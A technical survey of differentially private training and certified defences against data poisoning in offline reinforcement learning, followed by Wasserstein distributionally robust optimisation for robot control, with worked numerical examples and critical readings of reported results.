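Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on the batch), and takes a small step that way. Abadi and colleagues modified this procedure in 2016 to satisfy DP. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivORL*, call the result, DP-SGD, the most popular way to train a model with DP. It works as follows:

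1. The algorithm includes each record in the current batch with a small probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, using Clip(g) = min{1, C/‖g‖} · g.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and updates the parameters. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
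4. After the last step, an accounting method combines the privacy losses of all the steps into one ε and one δ for the whole run.

Suppose nine of the ten demonstrations in a batch have gradients of length 1, and the tenth, recorded with a miscalibrated camera, has a gradient of length 20. In ordinary training, the faulty demonstration moves the average gradient by 2. If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of C = 1, it moves the average by at most 0.1, the same as any other demonstration. Clipping alone does not satisfy differential privacy, which requires randomness, so training also adds noise to hide the remaining influence.

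The noise also hides part of what the network should learn. In a network with 10,000 parameters and σ = 1, the noise vector has length about √10,000 · C = 100C, while ten clipped gradients add up to at most 10C. Much of the noise cancels over many steps, because its direction is random at each step while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. The remaining noise still harms learning most when the network is large and the batches are small.

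Sampling lowers the bound on total privacy loss, because a record outside the batch has no effect on that step. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rio, Barlier and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one step has privacy level ε₀ for the records in its batch, then T steps with sampling rate q have a total level of roughly qε₀√T, up to a constant. For q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, that is about ε₀, whereas adding up ε₀ for every step would give 10,000ε₀.

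### One time step or one whole demonstration

A record in image classification is an image, but in control it can be either a transition (a state, an action, the reward received and the next state) or a trajectory, the full sequence of transitions in one run. Gong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who contributes a single insulin adjustment and its effect, and a driver who contributes a whole trip from home to work.

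Whether to limit the influence of single transitions or whole trajectories depends on how errors enter the data. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. If an attacker changes one action during data collection, the robot passes through different states for the rest of the run, so the whole trajectory counts as corrupted. An attacker who edits the log afterwards corrupts only the edited transitions. A miscalibrated camera resembles interference during collection, because it spoils every observation in a demonstration.

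Differential privacy for single transitions gives almost no protection for whole trajectories. If training satisfies DP at ε = 0.01 for one transition, the guarantee for a trajectory of 1,000 transitions weakens to ε = 10, which allows the probability of a training outcome to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Trajectory-level methods therefore combine the updates from all the transitions in a trajectory and clip the result to length C, so the same limit applies to long and short demonstrations. Liu et al. and Rio et al. adapted this step from DP-FedAvg, an algorithm that protects all of one user's data when many users train a model together. Recent work on private offline learning, such as *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026), also treats each trajectory as one record.

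### Several changed records at once

A faulty camera or a saboteur will usually affect more than one demonstration. The definition of DP covers one changed record, but it extends to r records through a property called group privacy. Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dᵣ the dataset with r changed records, and change the records one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any set S of policies by at most e^ε, so under pure DP, where δ = 0,

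Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^{rε} · Pr[M(Dᵣ) ∈ S].

When r records change, ε therefore becomes rε, and a positive δ grows to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(r−1)ε}). For example, if training has ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.000008 for one trajectory, it has ε = 0.5 and δ of about 0.0001 for ten. For a hundred trajectories, ε is 5, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of 148, so the protection is strong for a few records but weakens quickly as more change.

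### From privacy to a bound on reward

Liu and colleagues turn this property into a certificate, a computed bound that holds under stated assumptions. Work on offline learning measures success by reward, which training tries to make large, instead of cost. Let J be the expected total reward of a run, and suppose that the total always lies between 0 and b. Their theorem states that

J(poisoned) ≥ e^{−ε} · (J(clean) − bδ),

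where ε and δ already cover all r changed records.

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a reward X between 0 and b equals the integral of Pr[X > t] over t from 0 to b. The data affect the reward only through the trained policy, so by the post-processing property, DP limits how much poisoning can change each probability. Integrating the DP inequality gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned) + bδ, and rearranging gives the theorem.

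If b = 100, J(clean) = 80, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0001, the correction bδ is 0.01 and e^{−0.5} is about 0.607, so the certified reward is 0.607 × 79.99, or about 48.5. The average reward would not fall below that, whatever the poisoned records contained.

Applying the same reasoning to the shortfall b − X gives a better bound when the clean policy's expected reward is close to the maximum. The shortfall also lies between 0 and b, so poisoning can raise its expected value to at most e^ε(b − J(clean)) + bδ. In the example, the shortfall rises from 20 to at most 33, so the expected reward is guaranteed to be at least 67.0. The table continues the example with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.000008 for each trajectory.

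| Changed trajectories | Total ε | Certified reward, from the theorem | Certified reward, from the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 48.5 | 67.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 29.4 | 45.6 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 6.6 | none |

Both sides of the inequality refer to the same test environment, and only the training data differ. If the robot moves to a kitchen with new mugs, J(clean) itself may fall from 80 to 30, and the theorem does not limit that fall.

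J is also an average over the randomness of training, so it does not describe any single trained network. A user with one robot may care more about the chance of getting a bad policy, and DP also limits how much poisoning can raise that chance. With ε = 0.5, if 2% of training runs on clean data produce a policy that drops most mugs, at most 3.3% of runs on the poisoned data will.

To use the theorem, an engineer must estimate J(clean). Liu and colleagues train 50 policies on the same data with independent noise, run each ten times, and subtract a margin for sampling error from the average. For 500 runs and 99.9% confidence, the margin is 0.087b, which lowers the certified reward in the example from 48.5 to 43.2. The inequality behind this margin assumes independent runs, but the ten runs of each policy share the same training outcome. A more careful calculation treats only the 50 policies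 as independent, which raises the margin to 0.28b and lowers the certified reward to 31.8.

### Certifying single actions

An average reward can hide a serious mistake at a critical moment, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues therefore also certify individual actions, for robots or games with a finite list of actions. In a given state each of the 50 policies votes for an action, and the system takes the one with the most votes. Let p₁ be the probability that a freshly trained policy votes for the leading action and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. Under pure DP, poisoning can lower p₁ to e^{−ε}p₁ and raise p₂ to e^ε·p₂. The leading action stays in front if

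p₁ / p₂ > e^{2ε}.

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the ratio is 9 and the action is safe for any total ε below 1.1. At ε = 0.05 per trajectory, the action stays safe with up to 21 changed trajectories. But the engineer can only estimate p₁ and p₂ from 50 votes. Even if all 50 votes agree on one of three possible actions, the engineer can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.85 and p₂ at most 0.15, at 99.9% confidence, which lowers the limit on ε to about 0.88.

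*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, also relies on voting but adds no noise. It divides the trajectories into separate groups, for instance 50, and trains one policy on each. Each trajectory's group depends only on its own contents, so adding or removing a trajectory can affect only one of the 50 policies, and K such changes can alter at most K votes. If 35 policies vote for one action and 15 for another, the gap is 20, and the choice survives nine changes because each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas a DP certificate holds with high probability. But it can never cover more changes than about half the number of groups, and adding groups leaves each policy with less training data.

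COPA's certificate for total reward is much more restrictive. Wu and colleagues start from a fixed initial state and work out every action that K changes could make the vote select. They follow each action to the next state, repeat the calculation there, and take the lowest total reward on any branch. The search needs a finite list of actions, because otherwise it could have infinitely many branches at every state. It also needs a deterministic environment, in which each action leads to exactly one next state. A robot arm with continuous motor commands and slightly unpredictable contact forces violates both conditions.

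Even where the search is possible, the tree grows exponentially with the length of the run. Liu and colleagues report that this growth limited COPA to the first 400 of 2,000 steps in the video game Freeway and the first 75 of 600 in Breakout. The DP certificate needs no search because it treats the whole run, including its randomness, as something computed from the trained policy. It therefore also covers continuous actions and random environments.

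### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested their certificates on Freeway and Breakout with DQN and C51, two standard training algorithms for discrete actions. They also tested them on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous joint commands, using the IQL algorithm. Each dataset held two million transitions, divided into 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah. The table shows the results for DQN at the noise levels where the private policies scored about as well as COPA.

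| Game | Method | Average score | Changed trajectories tolerated, average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No protection | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | DP, σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No protection | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | DP, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |

Both methods lowered the score by about a sixth. DP tolerated far more changes than COPA in Freeway and slightly more in Breakout. In the states with the clearest votes, it tolerated about five times as many changes in Freeway (66 against 13) and four times as many in Breakout (99 against 25). The two scales differ slightly because Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

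More noise increased tolerance but lowered scores, by an amount that varied with the algorithm. At σ = 2 in Breakout, DQN still scored 268, but C51 fell from 389 to 103. In Half Cheetah, the average score fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as σ rose from 1 to 3.

In the best-known result, which concerns total reward, Liu and colleagues certify that expected reward falls by no more than 50% when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned in Freeway, or up to 2.05% in Breakout. They report 0.008% for COPA in Freeway. That percentage cannot refer to the same data, because 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory. One trajectory is 0.008% of a dataset of 12,500. Comparing 7.17% with 0.008% therefore overstates how much better the new method would do if both were tested on the same data.

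These results depend heavily on the privacy accounting method. Liu and colleagues obtained their strongest certificates with Rényi DP, a variant that bounds an average of powers of the probability ratio and gives a tighter total over many training steps. Its bound on reward is e^{−ε} · b · (J/b)^{α/(α−1)}, where α > 1 sets the power. With α = 10 and the earlier numbers, the bound is 47.3, close to the 48.5 from ordinary DP. But in the Freeway experiment at σ = 2, changing only the accounting from ordinary to Rényi raised the average number of tolerated trajectories from 0.7 to 58.7.

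The 7% figure is also hard to reconcile with the training settings. It corresponds to 70 poisoned trajectories out of 976. If the stated batch size of 32 counts trajectories, an average batch contains 2.3 poisoned ones, which can together shift the update by 2.3C in one direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of at most 3C. Over ten updates, the shifts add up to 23C, while the standard deviation of the noise grows to at most about 9.5C because the noise partly cancels. A DP guarantee must cover data that shift the updates this way, so it could not guarantee half the reward after even ten such updates. The certificate may assume that each update samples far fewer trajectories, but Liu and colleagues report only the noise levels, without the ε values behind them, so the figure needs an independent check.

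Liu and colleagues' tests with actual attacks do not depend on the accounting. On Half Cheetah with σ = 2, reversing the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories lowered the average score from 87.0 to 68.5, and doing so in 20% lowered it to 61.0. Both scores stayed above their certified minimums, 48.8 and 23.2. Random rewards did less damage. The policies tolerated these attacks, but the paper gives no scores for unprotected policies under the same attacks, so it is unclear how much of the tolerance came from DP.

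### What private training costs

Research on private reinforcement learning suggests a greater loss of performance. It aims to protect the people whose data is used, but the training methods are the same, and the papers usually report ε.

The model-based method of Rio and colleagues first trains an ensemble of neural networks, with trajectory-level DP, to predict the next state and the reward. It then trains the policy entirely in simulation, with these networks as the simulator. By the post-processing property, the policy is as private as the simulator. Rio and colleagues collected 30,000 trajectories for each of three simple control tasks, each involving a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The scores below have a maximum of 1,000, and δ is 0.00001.

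| Task | Score without privacy | Score with weaker privacy | Score with stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 796 | 817 (ε = 22.3) | 779 (ε = 5.1) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 976 | 816 (ε = 85.0) | 758 (ε = 8.2) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 805 | 772 (ε = 94.2) | 698 (ε = 17.0) |

The losses look modest, and on Pendulum the weaker setting lost nothing. These values of ε may give adequate protection against someone trying to extract private data, but they are far too large for a useful robustness certificate. At ε = 5.1, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees the Pendulum policy a score of only 4.7 out of 1,000 after a change to a single trajectory.

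On Half Cheetah, with 2,003 trajectories, the model-based method never reached a reasonable ε. The average score was 10,931 for the non-private baseline, 8,792 with clipping but no noise, and 3,697 with a noise multiplier of 0.001. Liu and colleagues used a dataset of almost the same size and noise multipliers of 1 to 3, and lost at most 14%. The two methods train different networks for different purposes, but a thousandfold difference in tolerable noise is another reason to want a replication.

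Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, studied a setting in which new data keep arriving. Their algorithm uses each trajectory in one update and then discards it, so the privacy loss for a trajectory does not accumulate over updates. They compared it with PPO, a standard non-private algorithm. The values of ε below follow from their formula with δ = 0.00001. (For a separate drug-dosing task they give ε ≈ 38 at a noise multiplier of 0.1, where the formula gives 95.)

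| Task | PPO | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 493 | 496 (ε ≈ 5) | 376 (ε ≈ 1.6) |
| Acrobot | −82 | −83 (ε ≈ 5) | −90 (ε ≈ 1.6) |
| Half Cheetah | 2,106 | 1,549 (ε ≈ 290) | 1,328 (ε ≈ 95) |
| Hopper | 2,208 | 645 (ε ≈ 290) | 809 (ε ≈ 95) |

On CartPole and Acrobot, which have few state variables and discrete actions, privacy at ε ≈ 5 barely reduced reward. On the two simulated running and hopping robots, the policies lost between 25% and 70% of their reward at values of ε that guarantee practically no privacy. Hopper scored higher with more noise, but the difference is within the measurement uncertainty.

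Gong and colleagues instead train a generative model with DP to produce synthetic data, which anyone can then use to train policies. In maze-navigation tasks, policies trained on their synthetic transitions reached average normalised returns of 51.9 at ε = 1 and 69.3 at ε = 10, compared with 11.7 and 18.9 for the best competing method. The improvement comes partly from training the generative model on public data before training it on the sensitive data. The DP guarantee does not cover the public data, so it does not protect against poisoning of that data.

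Larger datasets are the most reliable way to reduce the performance lost to privacy noise. The noise in the average update is inversely proportional to the expected number of trajectories in a batch, which is qK for a dataset of K trajectories. Lowering q reduces the privacy loss, but with a fixed dataset it also shrinks the batches and so increases the noise. With a hundred times as many trajectories, an engineer could cut q to a tenth of its previous value and still have batches ten times larger. Rio and colleagues estimate that a strong guarantee, with ε below 1, would need datasets orders of magnitude larger than their 30,000 trajectories. Private language models have used data from a million to a billion users. Common benchmarks for offline control contain tens to thousands of trajectories, and few robotics laboratories could record millions of demonstrations.

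Some tasks may not need this protection. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies attackers who alter only the rewards, in tasks where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. It tests, by solving an optimisation problem, whether an attacker can impose a chosen policy with small changes to the rewards. In some tasks the attacker cannot, because the features leave too little freedom to make that policy look best. The test also predicted whether attacks succeeded in more realistic environments that fit the linear model only approximately. An engineer could run such a test before accepting the drawbacks of private training, though it does not cover corrupted states or actions.

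## The case for training against the worst nearby distribution

A certificate from private training compares policies in one fixed test environment, so it doesn't bound how badly a robot performs after it moves to a new kitchen. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) addresses this move by choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the training data.

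If the kitchen's distribution is in that ball, the robot's expected cost there cannot exceed this worst case, so the designer doesn't need to know which distribution the kitchen has.

### Why the distance should be physical

Suppose the arm has lifted all 200 training mugs. The usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball only reweights those mugs, so the worst-case failure rate over the distributions in it is 0 at any radius, and training has nothing left to improve. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with narrower mugs, some of which the arm may drop. This is why Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prefer Wasserstein balls to balls based on KL and other f-divergences. They consider f-divergence balls effective when the set of possible data points is fixed.

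The radius ρ of a Wasserstein ball also has a unit, so an engineer who suspects that the simulated mugs are all about 2 millimetres too wide knows that ρ has to be at least 2 millimetres. A KL radius of 0.1 can't be converted to millimetres in this way.

The designer can also adapt the distance to the task. Zhu and colleagues describe a two-fingered gripper that tolerates a small error in a block's position in one direction but misses the block if the error is in the perpendicular direction. The two errors are equal in Euclidean distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive direction more weight when fitting a model of the block's motion, so that fitting reduces the errors that make the gripper miss. In an ambiguity set, however, a larger weight increases the distance assigned to shifts in that direction, so the ball contains fewer of them. There, the quantities likely to vary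 most should have low weights.

### A penalty on the slope of the cost

Fix a policy and write f(E) for its cost in environment E. Assume that f is L-Lipschitz, so that moving the environment by a distance d changes the cost by at most L·d. Take any transport plan from the training distribution P̂ to another distribution P, and let E and E′ be the paired environments. Then

E[f(E′)] − E[f(E)] = E[f(E′) − f(E)] ≤ L · E[d(E, E′)].

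The inequality holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, whose average distance is W₁(P, P̂). For every P in the ball this distance is at most ρ, which gives the central inequality of the subject:

worst-case cost ≤ average cost + ρL.

In general, the bound ρL cannot be improved. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, W₁(P, Q) equals the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, over all 1-Lipschitz functions. For some L-Lipschitz costs, the increase in average cost is therefore exactly ρL.

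The bound is exact when the cost rises at its full slope L over enough distance. If f is a straight line, for example, shifting every environment by ρ in the uphill direction raises the average cost by ρL. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slot machine with average payout μ. The lowest average payout within distance ρ is exactly μ − ρ, because the reward is the payout itself and has slope 1.

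The bound is loose when the cost rises steeply over only a short range. Suppose a controller's cost is 1.00 for all mugs narrower than 8 centimetres, rises at 5 per centimetre over the next 0.01 centimetres, and then stays at 1.05. At ρ = 0.1 centimetres, the bound is 1.5 for training mugs narrower than 8 centimetres, although the cost never exceeds 1.05.

The inequality can change which controller a designer should choose. Suppose controller A has an average cost of 1.0 and L = 5 per centimetre, and controller B has an average cost of 1.2 and L = 2 per centimetre. If the bound is exact for both, their worst-case costs are as follows:

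| Radius ρ (cm) | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 0.067 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Ordinary training always selects A, while robust training selects A for radii below about 0.067 centimetres (0.2 divided by 3) and B for larger ones. If the bound is much looser for A than for B, the ranking in the table may be wrong.

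A designer can also train the policy to minimise the bound itself, which is average cost plus ρL. The second term is a Lipschitz penalty with weight ρ. It limits how fast the cost changes with the robot's surroundings, whereas the work on sensor errors concerned how fast the action changes with the state estimate. The penalty is small for a gripper that opens to fit each mug, because its cost hardly changes with the mug's width.

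For long runs, a finite L may not exist, even if the reward is bounded. Zhu and colleagues point out that the long-run value of a state is Lipschitz only if the reward and the robot's dynamics are both Lipschitz and differences between states do not grow too fast relative to the discounting of future rewards.

### Moving samples instead of searching over distributions

The Lipschitz bound uses only the steepest slope of the cost. A second duality result gives the worst case exactly and turns a search over infinitely many distributions into a separate search for each training environment.

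Imagine that an adversary may move each training environment to a new place but pays a price λ per unit of distance c(E′, E). The adversary's best result for one environment is

φ_λ(E) = max over E′ of { f(E′) − λ · c(E′, E) }.

The duality result states that

worst-case cost = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average of φ_λ(E) over the training environments }.

Every λ gives a valid upper bound, and the best λ gives the exact worst case. The Lipschitz bound is the special case in which c is plain distance and λ = L. Moving an environment then never raises the cost by more than the adversary's penalty for moving it, so φ_λ(E) = f(E) and the bound equals the average cost plus ρL.

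Sinha and colleagues simplify the problem further by fixing λ in advance instead of ρ. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It draws a training sample.
2. It moves the sample by gradient ascent on f(E′) − λ · c(E′, E), in about 15 small steps.
3. It updates the parameters by an ordinary gradient step on the cost of the moved sample.

The result protects against shifts within a radius equal to the average distance that the samples moved. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

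The second step is reliable only if λ is large enough. Suppose the loss for a mug whose width differs by w centimetres from the ideal is w², and c is squared distance. The adversary maximises w′² − λ(w′ − w)². For λ = 5, the solution is w′ = 1.25w, so a mug that is 2 centimetres off becomes 2.5 centimetres off. For λ below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty, and the adversary would move the mug infinitely far. In general, the penalty must curve more sharply than the loss. The adversary's objective then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly, and Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges at the same rate as ordinary training. A large λ corresponds to a small ρ, so the guarantee covers only small or moderate shifts. It also requires a smooth loss. For networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear unit, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, and Sinha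 and colleagues recommend smooth units instead.

Their algorithm closely resembles adversarial training, a common defence for image classifiers. It changes each training image by up to a fixed amount to raise the classifier's loss, then trains on the changed image. Adversarial training applies the same limit to every sample, while a Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance, so the adversary can leave most samples unchanged and move a few a long way. The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss with the same limit on each sample.

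Sinha and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training on images of handwritten digits. At the penalty they chose for perturbing the data, the search for the worst perturbation had a single peak for 98% of the training images, and their method did at least as well as adversarial training against perturbations too small to notice. At half that penalty, the search lost its single peak for more than 10% of the images. Their method also did worse than adversarial training against large perturbations. A new kitchen is a large perturbation by this standard, and the loss for a grasp depends on contact forces that are seldom smooth, so the convergence proof covers few realistic robot tasks.

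### Disturbances at every step

Gusts, slipping wheels and changes in joint friction act at every step of a run, whereas a mug stays the same throughout. Designers describe these disturbances through the transition probabilities P⁰(x, a), the distribution of the next state when the robot takes action a in state x. A Wasserstein ball around P⁰(x, a) contains the next-state distributions to guard against, such as one in which a wheel always stops a millimetre short.

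To combine these balls over a run, most work assumes that the worst distribution can be different at each time, state and action. The literature describes this as nature choosing separately at every step, and calls the property rectangularity. It makes the problem solvable backwards in time, because nature's choice at one step places no restriction on its choices at later steps. Write V_t(x) for the worst expected cost from step t onwards and c(x, a, x′) for the cost of one step. For a policy π,

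V_t(x) = E_{a∼π(x)} [ max over P in the ball around P⁰(x, a) of E_{x′∼P}[ c(x, a, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ] ].

This is the robust Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning, uses P⁰ instead of the maximum. The duality result applies to the maximum at each step, so the algorithm only has to search for a penalty λ and the worst place each possible next state could move to.

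Sinha and colleagues tested a simple version on balancing a pole on a cart. A run lasts at most 400 steps and ends early if the pole tips too far or the cart travels too far. After each training step, they moved the next state in the direction that lowered the immediate reward, which here meant tipping the pole slightly further. They ignored the effect on later rewards. They then changed the physics and measured how many steps the policies lasted, averaged over 1,000 runs.

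| Change to the simulator | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Robust training did not reduce performance in the original simulator. Both policies also lasted all 400 steps with a lighter pole, a longer pole and weaker gravity. The result is encouraging but comes without a certificate, because the radius of the ball changed during training. The robust policy was compared only with a policy trained on one set of physical parameters, so the table does not show whether varying the pole's mass and length in training would have worked as well.

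*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, by Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), applies a similar idea to simulated robots. To vary the physics in training, designers need to know which parameters will change and by how much, and they need a simulator that can reproduce the change, which is hard for wear and aerodynamic effects. Kuang and colleagues observe that any disturbance eventually acts through the robot's next state, so they look for the worst state within a distance ε of the next state, whatever the cause. When ε is small, the lowest value nearby is roughly V(s) − ε‖∇V(s)‖, where V is the expected future reward. They approximate the search with a penalty based on this gradient, which is a local form of the Lipschitz penalty. They report that the policies withstood several kinds of disturbance in standard simulated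 control tasks.

The method limits the displacement of each next state separately to ε, as adversarial training does. It matches the Wasserstein problem when all the transitions considered are deterministic. When transitions are random, a Wasserstein ball also allows rare but large displacements, which a search within ε misses.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

One class of robots has an exact solution. Let the state follow x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Ξw_t, where u_t is the control and w_t a random disturbance, and let the cost of each step be xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The engineer has a list of recorded disturbances. Nature may replace them with others, at a price of λ per unit of squared Wasserstein distance. Hafsi and colleagues restate the solution that Kim and Yang published in 2023. The worst-case cost stays quadratic in the state, and the best control is a linear function of the state plus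 an offset. The matrix Π_t of the quadratic cost follows from

Π_t = Q + Aᵀ(I + Π_{t+1}Φ)⁻¹Π_{t+1}A, where Φ = BR⁻¹Bᵀ − (1/λ)ΞΞᵀ.

As λ grows, the second term of Φ vanishes, and the formula reduces to that of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The penalty λ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of ΞᵀΠΞ at every later step. Below that threshold, a larger disturbance adds more to the controller's loss than to the penalty, so the worst case is infinite.

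Suppose a cart has one step left, and its position changes from x to x + u + w, where u is the control and w is the disturbance. The goal is to minimise u² plus the square of the final position. Every recorded disturbance is 0, so LQR sets u = −0.5x. At λ = 2, the worst-case disturbance is w = x + u, which doubles the offset that the controller leaves. After subtracting the penalty on the disturbance, the quantity to minimise is u² + 2(x + u)². The solution is u = −0.67x, so the robust controller corrects two thirds of the initial offset, whereas LQR corrects half.

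Protecting a policy against disturbances therefore requires a stronger response to the state, while protecting it against sensor errors requires a weaker one. A drone with a noisy camera in gusty wind needs both kinds of protection, and neither theory alone can determine how strongly it should respond.

Hafsi and colleagues compared robust and ordinary linear controllers on random problems with 2 to 50 state variables. With 50 variables and λ at five times the threshold, the robust controller's worst cost over a set of perturbations was on average 0.48 lower than the ordinary controller's, but its cost without perturbations was 0.06 higher. With λ at 25 times the threshold, its worst cost was 0.10 lower, and its cost without perturbations was not measurably higher. They report only these differences, so it is unclear how large the reductions are relative to the total cost.

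### Policy gradients for the worst case

Most robots have nonlinear dynamics, and engineers train their policies by following the gradient of the expected reward. The worst-case reward is harder to differentiate because the worst transition distribution depends on the policy and can jump when the policy changes slightly. Hafsi and colleagues show how to avoid differentiating the worst distribution.

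Picture the worst-case reward as the lowest of many curves, one for each way in which nature could choose. At any point, its slope is the slope of whichever curve is lowest there. Where two curves cross, the slope differs between the left and the right, but both values can still be calculated. If the worst case is unique, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇V_t(x) = E_{a∼π} [ G_t(x, a) · ∇log π_t(a | x) + E_{x′∼P⁰}[ ∇V_{t+1}(y*(x′)) ] ].

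G_t(x, a) is the worst-case value of action a, and y*(x′) is where nature moves the next state x′. The first term changes the probabilities of the current actions, as in ordinary policy gradients. The second term carries the effect on later steps back through the states nature has moved.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it

1. samples next states from the nominal model,
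2. searches over λ for the best price and moves each sampled state to its worst place,
3. fits one function to the worst-case values and another to their gradients.

After it reaches the first step, it updates the policy and starts again.

In the main test, a gambler sees the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and bets on whether the next ten tosses will give more or fewer. The gambler wins 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong bet or a tie, and may abstain. Without robustness, the best policy bets after every result except five heads. With a radius of ρ = 0.5, it bets after 6 of the 11 possible results, at ρ = 1 after 4, and at ρ = 2 after none. The algorithm found the exact solution at all three radii. In an inventory problem with 11 stock levels, it found the exact solution at the two smaller radii and chose a different order in 7% of cases at ρ = 2.

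Hafsi and colleagues also removed the second term of the gradient. The algorithm then chose the wrong action in about 63% of cases in the coin game and 86% in the inventory problem, compared with 67% and 91% for random choice. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, and without the second term the update described in the paper changes only the first step's parameters. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the value of robustness.

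The remaining tests use slot machines and a linear system with one state variable, not robots. In the linear system, a neural network learned a policy of the expected, nearly linear form. Research on Wasserstein methods in reinforcement learning is also hard to survey. Zhu and colleagues list five recurring uses of optimal transport in the field: ambiguity sets, reward signals, regularisers, limits on policy updates and losses for learned models. They find that researchers working on one use often ignore related ideas in another. They also omit most performance comparisons because the results depend so heavily on the task.

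### When nature can choose the worst at every step

Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible, but it also makes policies cautious. Suppose a wheeled robot may end each step up to 1 millimetre to the side of its intended path. Independent random errors of 1 millimetre would typically add up to about 10 millimetres over 100 steps. Rectangularity also allows errors in the same direction at every step, which would add up to 100 millimetres and could come from a worn tyre. It even allows errors that always push the robot towards the nearest obstacle, whether that is on the left or the right, which a tyre would not cause.

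In the coin game, after a result of no heads, a bet that the next result will have more heads wins 99.9% of the time with a fair coin. The worst distribution within ρ = 2 moves so many low results to zero heads that the bet loses 52% of the time, so the robust gambler abstains. But the bet still wins 97% of the time with a real coin that comes up heads 30% of the time, which is also exactly 2 away from the fair coin in Wasserstein distance.

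Feedback can limit how much disturbances accumulate. If the wheeled robot halves its sideways error at every step, pushes of 1 millimetre per step add up to at most 2 millimetres, however long the run. Letting the disturbance be chosen anew at every step therefore matters less for a robot that corrects its errors quickly than for one that can't correct them, such as an arm that has already dropped the mug.

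Designers can also choose whether to put the ball over environments or over transitions. If the uncertain quantity stays fixed during a run, like the weight of a load or the shape of a mug, a ball over environments keeps its worst-case value fixed for the whole run. Ren and Majumdar take this approach, measuring the distance between environments in a learned latent space. A ball over transitions suits gusts and other disturbances that change from step to step. A smaller ρ helps in either case, as in the coin game at ρ = 0.5, but it covers fewer of the shifts the robot may meet.

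### Costs that jump

Many robot failures are abrupt. A drone either hits a wall or misses it, so its cost jumps from 0 to 1 and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The inequality with ρL then gives no finite bound.

The worst-case collision rate is still limited. Suppose every training run passed 5 centimetres from the nearest collision, and let ρ be 1 centimetre. Moving a fraction m of the runs by 5 centimetres gives an average distance of 5m centimetres, which cannot exceed ρ, so m is at most 0.2. Under the worst distribution in the ball, 20% of runs therefore collide, though every training run was safe. The duality result gives the same answer. With a penalty of λ = 0.2 per centimetre, moving a run to a collision adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 1, so φ_λ is 0 for every run and the bound is λρ = 0.2.

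The figure of 20% assumes that some runs shift by five times the average amount, so it is appropriate only if large, rare displacements are plausible. If an engineer knows that no run can be off by more than 1 centimetre, the right set limits each run separately, as adversarial training does, and the worst case is no collisions. A limit of 1 square centimetre on the average squared distance lies in between. Moving a run by 5 centimetres then adds 25 square centimetres to the total, so at most 4% of runs collide.

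The same calculation shows why it helps to keep away from walls. The worst collision rate in this example is ρ divided by the clearance, so passing at 10 centimetres instead of 5 lowers it from 20% to 10%. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two routes, because neither produced a collision.

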